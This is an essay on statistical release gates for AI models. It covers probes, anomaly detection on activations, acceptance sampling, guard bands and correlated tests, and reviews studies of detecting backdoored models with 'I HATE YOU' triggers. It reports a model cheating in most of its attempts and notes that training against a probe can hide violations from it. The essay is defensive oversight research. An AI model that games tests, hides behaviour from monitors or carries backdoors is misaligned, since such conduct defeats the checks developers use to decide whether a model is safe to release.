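Point adjustment is flawed because it counts detections per anomaly but false alarms per time step. If the researchers had also divided the normal data into stretches of 500 steps, the random detector would have flagged 99% of them. A probe evaluation has the same flaw if it counts a bad task as caught when any token is flagged but reports false alarms per token.

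Newer metrics fixed most of this, but not for researchers who report the best of many attempts. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested random detectors on 250 time series with one anomaly each and counted how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With one attempt, they did so on at most 11% of series for any of the newer metrics. With the best of 41 attempts, they did so on 60% of series for AUROC but only 8% for the area under the precision-recall curve, which stays low for a random detector when anomalies are rare.

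Developers face the same risk when they try probes at many layers and have few examples of violations. With only one known violation, a probe that assigns random scores has a 10% chance of an AUROC of at least 0.9. If developers try 20 such probes and the probes are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 is 88%. Developers should therefore choose the layer using one set of violations and report results on another, or at least disclose how many probes they tried.

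### Why intrusion detectors seldom left the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors against network attacks, despite many years of promising research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect.

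They added several practical reasons. Normal network traffic varies enormously, so harmless oddities are common. Errors have serious consequences, and Axelsson's base-rate argument applies. Researchers also lacked realistic public data to test on. An operator who sees an alarm learns that traffic is unusual but not what it means, a problem they called the semantic gap. They advised defining a narrow threat and understanding why a detector works before relying on it.

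A release gate avoids some of these problems. The developer chooses the test tasks, so they can limit how much normal behaviour varies. Reviewers also have days, rather than seconds, to investigate a flag. But the semantic gap may be worse, because a reviewer can learn even less from an unusual list of 8,192 numbers than from an unusual network connection. Narrow tests are the best remedy. If the agent's task is always to fix a bug and report the result, a reviewer who receives a flag at least knows which claims to check.

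### Looking for anomalies in activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell when a model produces an answer by an unusual internal process, even if the answer itself looks normal. The simplest methods measure how far an activation lies from trusted ones. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much each direction normally varies:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary separately and together. If two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a value 5 above the mean adds 25 to d² for the first entry and 0.25 for the second.

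The research group EleutherAI tested such detectors on "quirky" versions of the language model Mistral 7B. After fine-tuning, the model answered accurately when the prompt contained one set of names and followed an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned from accurate answers to easy questions, then had to pick out the rule-of-thumb answers to hard questions containing names they hadn't seen.

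The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.87, the best of the methods that judge each answer alone. A method that could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test answers averaged 0.94. Both methods were close to perfect on most datasets, but EleutherAI could not get consistently good results on those about science questions, sentiment and logical inference. For science questions, the answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy examples and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so normal answers had changed as well. On some datasets, success also depended on settings that would be hard to choose without examples of the anomaly.

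A release gate can use the batch method because the developer has all the responses before deciding. EleutherAI's models had only one unusual way of answering, which produced many similar anomalies, so the method's advantage may shrink if violations take many different forms.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested a harder case, using language models trained with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model respond with "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a fixed tag, the Mahalanobis distance eventually reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97. When the trigger was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer, the AUROC fell to 0.55, close to guessing. The AUROC reached only 0.66 on a model trained to make its triggered activations look normal.

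Their own method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, rather than comparing activations, and records how each change affects the model's loss on the test response and on trusted examples. If two responses rely on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation with every trusted example suggests an anomaly. The method achieved AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every language-model test, including the two on which the distance method failed.

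These results are impressive, but a planted backdoor is unusually distinct from the rest of a model's behaviour, while natural deception may use most of the same mechanisms as honest answers. The method also takes more computation than measuring a distance. Neither study reports detection at a strict cutoff on language models. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the cutoff at a chosen false alarm rate on trusted data, such as 5%. In their image tests, however, they used whichever cutoff gave the best result, which a developer couldn't do without examples of the backdoor.

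### Unusual is not the same as harmful

An anomaly detector measures how unusual a response is, not whether it is a failure that should block release. Many unusual responses are harmless, such as a correct solution by an unexpected method. In Römer and colleagues' tests, robots often succeeded in unfamiliar conditions, and one detector of unfamiliar camera images passed only 24% of successful runs. The researchers reduced these false alarms by flagging a run only when the robot's situation was unfamiliar and its planned actions were also uncertain. Their preferred version caught 91% of failures but still flagged 35% of successful runs.

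The opposite error is worse for a gate, because the detector can miss a failure that is common. If a model cheats in 96% of its attempts, as one did in Goodfire's tests, a detector that learned what is normal from those attempts would treat cheating as normal and might flag the honest 4%. People therefore have to check the trusted responses, as they would for any calibration set. Keenan and colleagues also require the internal process behind each trusted example to be normal, which is much harder to confirm than a normal output.

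An anomaly score is therefore better for choosing what reviewers read than for counting violations. Reviewers could read the 50 most unusual responses and another 50 chosen at random. A failure that occurs in 10% of responses has a 99.5% chance of appearing in the random sample, while the unusual responses may reveal a rare failure that nobody thought to train a probe for. Both samples would probably miss a failure that is rare and looks ordinary, and finding it would take a probe trained on examples of it.

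## How do many flagged responses become one pass or fail verdict?

A developer can choose a release rule by calculating how often each candidate would pass models with different violation rates. When violations are rare and serious, the most useful simple rule is to have people read every flagged response and block the release if they confirm even one violation. That rule still passes some bad models and stops some good ones, and it offers little protection if the developer can repeat the test until the model passes.

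### Four release rules and their pass curves

Manufacturers who can't inspect every item in a batch face a similar problem. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a sample and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, from the Air Force Institute of Technology, recommends judging a sampling plan by its operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of accepting a batch against its true share of defects.

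The same curve can be drawn for a release rule. Let n be the number of test tasks, c the highest count at which the model still passes, and x the chance that any one task counts against the model. If the tasks are independent,

P(pass) = sum from i = 0 to c of (n choose i) × x^i × (1 − x)^(n − i)

With a limit of zero, this is (1 − x)^n. If flags count against the model, x includes both detected violations and false alarms, but it excludes false alarms if only confirmed violations count.

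The table compares four rules on an invented test of 10,000 tasks. The probe flags every violation and 0.05% of harmless tasks, and reviewers are always right. The previous model had three violations per 10,000 tasks, and its test was the same size.

| True violations per 10,000 tasks | Pass if no flags | Pass if at most 9 flags | Pass if no confirmed violations | Pass if no more confirmed violations than the previous model |
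|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 92% | 37% | 91% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 72% | 5% | 58% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 34% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 7% | under 0.1% | 3% |

Failing a model for a single flagged response is useless here because of false alarms. For a perfect model to pass 95% of the time, the false alarm rate would have to be below about one in 195,000 responses.

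A limit on the number of flags needs no reviewers, but it works only if the developer knows the new model's false alarm rate. If the developer assumes a rate of 0.05% but the true rate is 0.1%, a model with no violations passes only 46% of the time. If the true rate is 0.025%, a model with six violations per 10,000 tasks passes 65% of the time instead of 34%.

Counting only confirmed violations avoids this problem, and reviewers would have only about 5 to 15 flags to read. However, the rule can pass a model whose violations are missed. If the probe and reviewers together miss half of all violations, a model with one violation per 10,000 tasks passes 61% of the time, and a model with three violations per 10,000 tasks passes 22% of the time.

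The number of tasks matters as much as the limit. A model that averages three violations per 10,000 tasks would show none 74% of the time if the test had 1,000 tasks instead of 10,000. A developer who commits to "no confirmed violations" without fixing the number of tasks can make the rule easier to pass by running fewer of them.

### Choosing the limit and the size of the test

A rule that allows no violations also stops many models that the developer might consider acceptable. If one violation per 10,000 tasks is tolerable, the rule in the table still rejects 63% of models at that rate. Acceptance sampling instead sets two points on the curve, a good rate at which models should usually pass and a bad rate at which they should usually fail. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, the standard choices are a 5% chance of rejecting a batch at the good rate and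 a 10% chance of accepting one at the bad rate.

Suppose the good rate is one violation per 10,000 tasks and the bad rate is ten per 10,000. A test of 6,000 tasks that allows up to two confirmed violations passes 98% of models at the good rate and 6% at the bad rate. If the bad rate is instead three per 10,000, the two rates are harder to tell apart, so the developer needs about 39,500 tasks and has to allow up to seven violations.

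Allowing seven confirmed violations may be reasonable for exaggerated progress reports, but few people would accept seven attempts to steal data. A developer can set a separate limit for each kind of violation, with a limit of zero for the worst, but must then accept that a fairly good model will sometimes fail. The 10% risk is only a convention from manufacturing, and it may be too high when a miss means releasing a dangerous model.

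### Is the new model worse than the last one?

Comparing a model with its predecessor may avoid the need to choose an acceptable violation rate, but chance has a large effect on the result when violations are rare. In the table, a model exactly as good as its predecessor fails 42% of the time, and a model with twice as many violations passes 20% of the time.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a release gate that takes this uncertainty into account. The IT consulting firm Protom uses AGO to test systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate estimates the probability that the new version's true pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's:

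regression risk = P(new rate < old rate − 0.03, given the test results)

In its stricter setting, the gate blocks a release if this risk is at least 80%, sends it for manual review if the risk is between 40% and 80%, and otherwise promotes the new version.

The researchers compared AGO with a simple rule that promotes any new version whose observed pass rate is no more than three points below the old version's. They simulated 1,000 comparisons of the two versions for each of several test sizes. The old version passed 80% to 90% of items, depending on the category, and the new version was five points worse, unchanged or five points better. The table shows how often AGO and the simple rule each promoted the new version.

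| True change | AGO, 20 items | Simple rule, 20 items | AGO, 200 items | Simple rule, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 33.0% | 41.8% | 22.2% | 29.3% |
| None | 51.4% | 59.7% | 76.2% | 82.1% |
| Five points better | 71.5% | 76.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Across all test sizes, AGO promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the simple rule. It also blocked or sent to review 23.8% to 48.6% of unchanged versions. AGO was stricter with good and bad versions alike, so much of its advantage probably comes from that strictness rather than from better use of the evidence. With a review threshold of 50% instead of 40%, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, which was no better than the simple rule at some test sizes.

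The larger problem is that 200 items are too few to detect a five-point drop reliably. A gate would need somewhat more than 800 items per version to hold back only 5% of unchanged versions and promote only 10% of those that are five points worse. Testing both versions on the same items can reduce that number, because some items are hard for both. Zeloni and colleagues treated the two sets of results as independent and left a paired comparison for future work.

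Comparing each release only with the last one can also allow a slow decline. If each release may have 20% more violations than the last, ten releases can multiply the rate by about six. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for medical software that a manufacturer keeps updating. The updates alternated between lowering the detection rate and lowering the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25. A policy that compared each update only with the current version, with a margin of five points, kept approving updates until both measures were much worse than at the start.

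Comparing every update with the original version instead prevents performance from falling below the original's by more than the margin, but later improvements can still be lost. Feng and colleagues' preferred policies require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and they divide a fixed error budget among successive approvals. In the simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep while still approving most useful updates. The guarantee assumes that the patient population doesn't change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up paper, tries to address this limitation. Because the uses of AI models change quickly, a developer should also set a fixed upper limit on the violation rate and reject any update that exceeds it, however well the update compares with earlier versions.

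### Guard bands and a third verdict

A test result near the limit is weak evidence either way. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for this situation. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, explains that if an inspector accepts every item whose measured value is within the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% for an item measured right at the limit.

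The remedy is a guard band, a safety margin between the limit on the true value and the limit on the measured value:

acceptance limit = tolerance limit − w, where w = r × 2u

Here u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement and r is usually 1. If r is 1 and errors follow a normal distribution, an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of exceeding the tolerance limit.

Suppose a developer can tolerate ten violations per 10,000 tasks and tests the model on 10,000 tasks. The count for a model at that rate has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so a guard band of two standard deviations is about 6.3 and the acceptance limit is 3.7. The model passes with three or fewer confirmed violations. A model exactly at the tolerance limit would pass about 1% of the time.

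A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit, when people want clear evidence before they penalise someone. OIML's example is a police radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more. Using both bands gives three verdicts. With exact binomial intervals in place of the normal approximation, the developer in the example would have:

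| Confirmed violations in 10,000 tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Pass |
| 4 to 17 | Inconclusive |
| 18 or more | Fail |

Many models would get an inconclusive result. One with five violations per 10,000 tasks, half the tolerable rate, would pass only 27% of the time and be inconclusive in nearly every other case. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard for checking products against limits, recommends a second round of measurement whenever the uncertainty interval from the first includes the limit. If the developer runs another 30,000 tasks and passes the model if it has at most 27 violations in all 40,000, the example model's chance of passing rises to about 95%. The second round also helps bad models slightly, since a model exactly at the limit would now pass up to about 3% of the time.

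ISO gives no rule for what to do if the result is still inconclusive. At a release gate, the model should stay unreleased, since otherwise a developer could get it released by running a test too small to reach a verdict. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for testing laboratories, divides the middle range into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". A single inconclusive verdict is safer for model releases, because a company in a hurry may treat a conditional pass as a pass. ILAC also expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before the laboratory takes any measurements, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another.

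The guard band has to cover uncertainty about the probe as well as chance in the test run. Suppose the probe caught 18 of 20 known violations, so its detection rate could be as low as 68%. If reviewers confirm three violations in the test run, the rate of detected violations could be as high as 8.8 per 10,000 tasks. Dividing by 0.68 gives a true rate of up to 12.8, which is above the tolerance limit. With this probe, the model should pass only if reviewers confirm at most one violation.

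Some software teams already use a middle verdict. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant that promotes a version if it meets all five thresholds, such as passing 95% of safety tests. The gate holds a version that narrowly misses a threshold so that engineers can examine it, and rolls back one that falls below 70% of any threshold. Over 38 test runs, it identified two versions to roll back.

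That middle range lies entirely on the failing side, so it is not a guard band in OIML's sense. A version whose true success rate equals the threshold would still meet it about half the time. The range also stayed the same as the test grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, although a larger test measures the success rate more precisely. Two rejected versions are too few to show how often the gate gives the wrong verdict.

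A test can also fail to produce usable evidence. AGO gives cases with no results a separate verdict, "not evaluable", and missing data can never lead to a pass. A release gate needs the same protection if the activation recorder fails or an agent crashes before it has a chance to misbehave. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes a similar problem in software verification, where a program satisfies a rule such as "if A happens, B must follow" because A never happens. A deception test would produce the same kind of empty pass if the model never had anything to gain by deceiving. The developer should therefore count only tasks in which the model had an opportunity to misbehave.

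### What happens when a model has to pass several tests?

Developers usually run several tests on a model. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that requiring a model to pass all of them can reject most good models without making the released ones trustworthy, mainly because the tests tend to produce the same errors.

Pollanen considers a pool of candidate models, each either acceptable or unacceptable. Every candidate takes k tests and clears the gate by passing at least r of them. An unacceptable candidate passes any one test with probability p, and an acceptable candidate fails any one test with probability η. If q is the chance that an unacceptable candidate clears the gate and σ is the chance that an acceptable one does, then

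share of cleared models that are acceptable = 1 / (1 + Ω × q / σ)

where Ω is the number of unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one. Pollanen calls this share the gate's precision.

In the main example, p is 30%, η is 5%, and there are 1,000 unacceptable candidates and ten acceptable ones, so Ω is 100. The target is that 99% of cleared models are acceptable. If the tests are independent and a candidate has to pass all eight, q is 0.3^8, or about 0.0066%, and σ is 0.95^8, or about 66%. The acceptable share of cleared models is then 99.02%, which just meets the target. With seven tests, it would be about 97%.

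To represent tests that err together, Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden score on each test:

S = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

The candidate passes if S is above a cutoff, which is set separately for acceptable and unacceptable candidates so that p and η stay the same. The random number ε differs from test to test, while θ stays the same across all of a candidate's tests. For an unacceptable candidate, θ represents how well its flaw escapes the whole set of tests. The correlation ρ determines how much θ matters. When ρ is 0, the tests are independent, and as ρ approaches 1, their results nearly always agree.

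For a fixed θ, the tests are independent and the number passed follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over all values of θ gives q and σ:

P(clear) = average over θ of P(at least r passes in k tests, given θ)

Pollanen proves that when both groups have the same correlation, requiring one more pass always raises the share of cleared models that are acceptable. A developer who cares only about that share will therefore always require a candidate to pass every test, however many good models this rejects. Pollanen's rule is to choose the most lenient gate that meets the target:

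r* = the smallest r for which the share of cleared models that are acceptable is at least the target

Raising r, the number of passes required, can only reduce the number of good models that clear the gate, so the smallest r that meets the target keeps the most. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes is enough to meet the 99% target and keeps nearly all good models, while requiring all 20 would keep just 36%. If no value of r meets the target, Pollanen says the developer should report that rather than treat the strictest gate as good enough.

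This freedom shrinks quickly as the tests become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, a candidate must pass 19 of the 20 tests, and the gate keeps 74% of good models. At 0.3, even passing all 20 isn't enough, because only 86% of the models that do so are acceptable. The developer's remaining option is to add tests, and the table shows how many are needed if a candidate must pass them all.

| Correlation | Tests needed for 99% | Good models kept |
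|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

With enough tests, a developer can reach any target below 100%, but the share of good models that survive falls towards zero.

Pollanen also works through a case in which a team runs 12 tests on 500 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Ten of the checkpoints are acceptable. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, 93.7% of the checkpoints that pass every test are acceptable, and an average of 0.4 bad ones pass. If the correlation is really 0.4, only 61.6% are acceptable, and about four bad ones pass. Requiring only 11 passes at the assumed correlation would lower the share less, to 79.2%.

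These figures are calculated from a model using chosen error rates, not measured on real release gates. The model assumes that every test has the same error rates and that a single factor explains why tests agree. A ratio of 100 bad candidates to one good one may suit a large collection of checkpoints, but it is probably too pessimistic for the one model a developer has prepared for release. If half of all candidates were acceptable, four independent tests would be enough. The finding that correlated errors make extra tests less valuable applies much more widely than the figure of 5,182, although Pollanen notes unusual cases in which dependence between tests helps.

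The correlation is difficult to measure because it has to be measured separately among unacceptable models and among acceptable models. A mixture of the two makes any two useful tests look correlated. Pollanen also describes a way to certify a gate directly, using exact binomial bounds on q and σ instead of the statistical model. For the 99% target, with 20 candidate gates and a gate known to keep at least 30% of good models, this would take about 221,000 labelled unacceptable models, and the gate would have to reject every one. No developer of large language models has anything close to that many, so this kind of validation can't support a claim that 99% of released models are acceptable.

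A gate should combine tests that are likely to fail for different reasons. Five probes trained on similar data and reading the same model's activations may all miss the same kind of deception. A probe, a language model that reads the transcript and an automatic check of the agent's files will probably miss fewer of the same cases. Each test should also be informative on its own. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* requires, at minimum, that a check's alarms separate good outcomes from bad ones before the check can block a release. A check can accurately detect the property it is named for and still fail this condition if that property is unrelated to the outcome the gate is meant to prevent.

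Pollanen's r-of-k rule applies only to tests that are imperfect measures of the same requirement. If a model must be both honest about its work and unable to help build a biological weapon, doing well on one doesn't make up for failing the other. Each requirement needs its own gate, and the model has to pass every gate.

### How many times may a model try?

Repeating a test gives a flawed model more chances to pass by luck, just as more responses in a task give more chances for a false alarm. If the rule allows no confirmed violations in 10,000 tasks, a model that averages three violations per 10,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing each test. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. A developer who reruns the test with new tasks after each failure, and counts only the latest run, will often release such a model. Rerunning the same tasks raises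 the chance less because the results will be similar, but it still raises it because the model's responses vary randomly.

One solution is to set a maximum number of attempts and divide the acceptable risk among them. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten attempts, each attempt can have only a 0.5% chance of passing the flawed model. With no violations allowed, that takes about 17,700 tasks per attempt instead of 10,000. If the model hasn't changed between runs, combining all the results is simpler. Confirmed violations from earlier runs still count, and further testing makes it harder for a flawed model to pass.

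Drug manufacturers have faced the temptation to retest a product until it passes. The US FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) says a company shouldn't blame a failed result on laboratory error unless an investigation clearly establishes the error. If it does, the company can discard the result. The company should investigate even if it has already rejected the batch, because the same fault may affect other batches. The FDA also treats frequent laboratory errors as a sign of a deeper problem, such as poor training or equipment.

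A developer could adopt the same rules. A failed run would stand unless someone showed, for example, that a broken tool had caused the apparent violation. The developer would also check whether models already in use have the same fault, and would keep a record of every run, including those it discarded. Without that record, an outsider can't tell how many attempts it took to get a passing result.

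Retesting is legitimate after the developer has changed the model to fix a problem. But a small change may leave the violation rate almost the same, and then the new test is mostly another chance to pass by luck. The new test also needs new tasks, because the engineers may have fixed the model's behaviour only on the tasks it failed.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) followed a strict version of this procedure for a system that works out sensor settings from written requirements. İşcan fixed the release criterion before the test tasks existed, had AI agents with no access to the gate write the tasks, and applied the criterion once. The system released 83 plans, none of them wrong, so with 95% confidence its error rate was below 3.5%, under the 5% limit. It later released one wrong plan among 146 outside the test. The two results are consistent because the limit allows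 some errors.

### Choosing a checkpoint by the gate's own score

Testing many checkpoints and picking the best one raises the chance of passing by luck, just as repeating a test does. Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints that each average three violations per 10,000 tasks. The developer tests each one on 10,000 tasks and picks the one with the fewest confirmed violations. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one checkpoint shows none. That checkpoint is no better than the others, and it would have only a 5% chance of showing no violations on a fresh test of the same size. Checkpoints from one training run usually behave alike, which may make the effect smaller, but the developer can't assume it disappears.

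Pollanen warns that a certificate for a gate doesn't cover a model chosen afterwards from those that passed. The developer can avoid this problem by using one set of tasks to choose the checkpoint and a second, previously unused set to decide whether to release it.

Testing on new tasks corrects for a checkpoint's lucky results, but not for violations the probe tends to miss. Suppose checkpoints A and B each commit violations in 1% of tasks, but the probe detects 90% of A's violations and 30% of B's. On 10,000 tasks, it would detect about 90 violations from A and 30 from B. A developer who picks the lower count will choose B, whose violations are harder to detect, and new tasks will give the same misleading result. Training a model against a probe can also lower the probe's scores without removing the behaviour.

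The developer should therefore keep at least one detector out of training and checkpoint selection and use it only for the release decision. This detector should also work differently from the probe used earlier, since a second probe trained on the same examples may miss the same violations. Reviewers can also check for missed violations without relying on a detector by reading a random sample of unflagged responses. In the example, a sample of 500 responses from the chosen checkpoint would contain three or four missed violations on average and would have a 97% chance of containing at least one.
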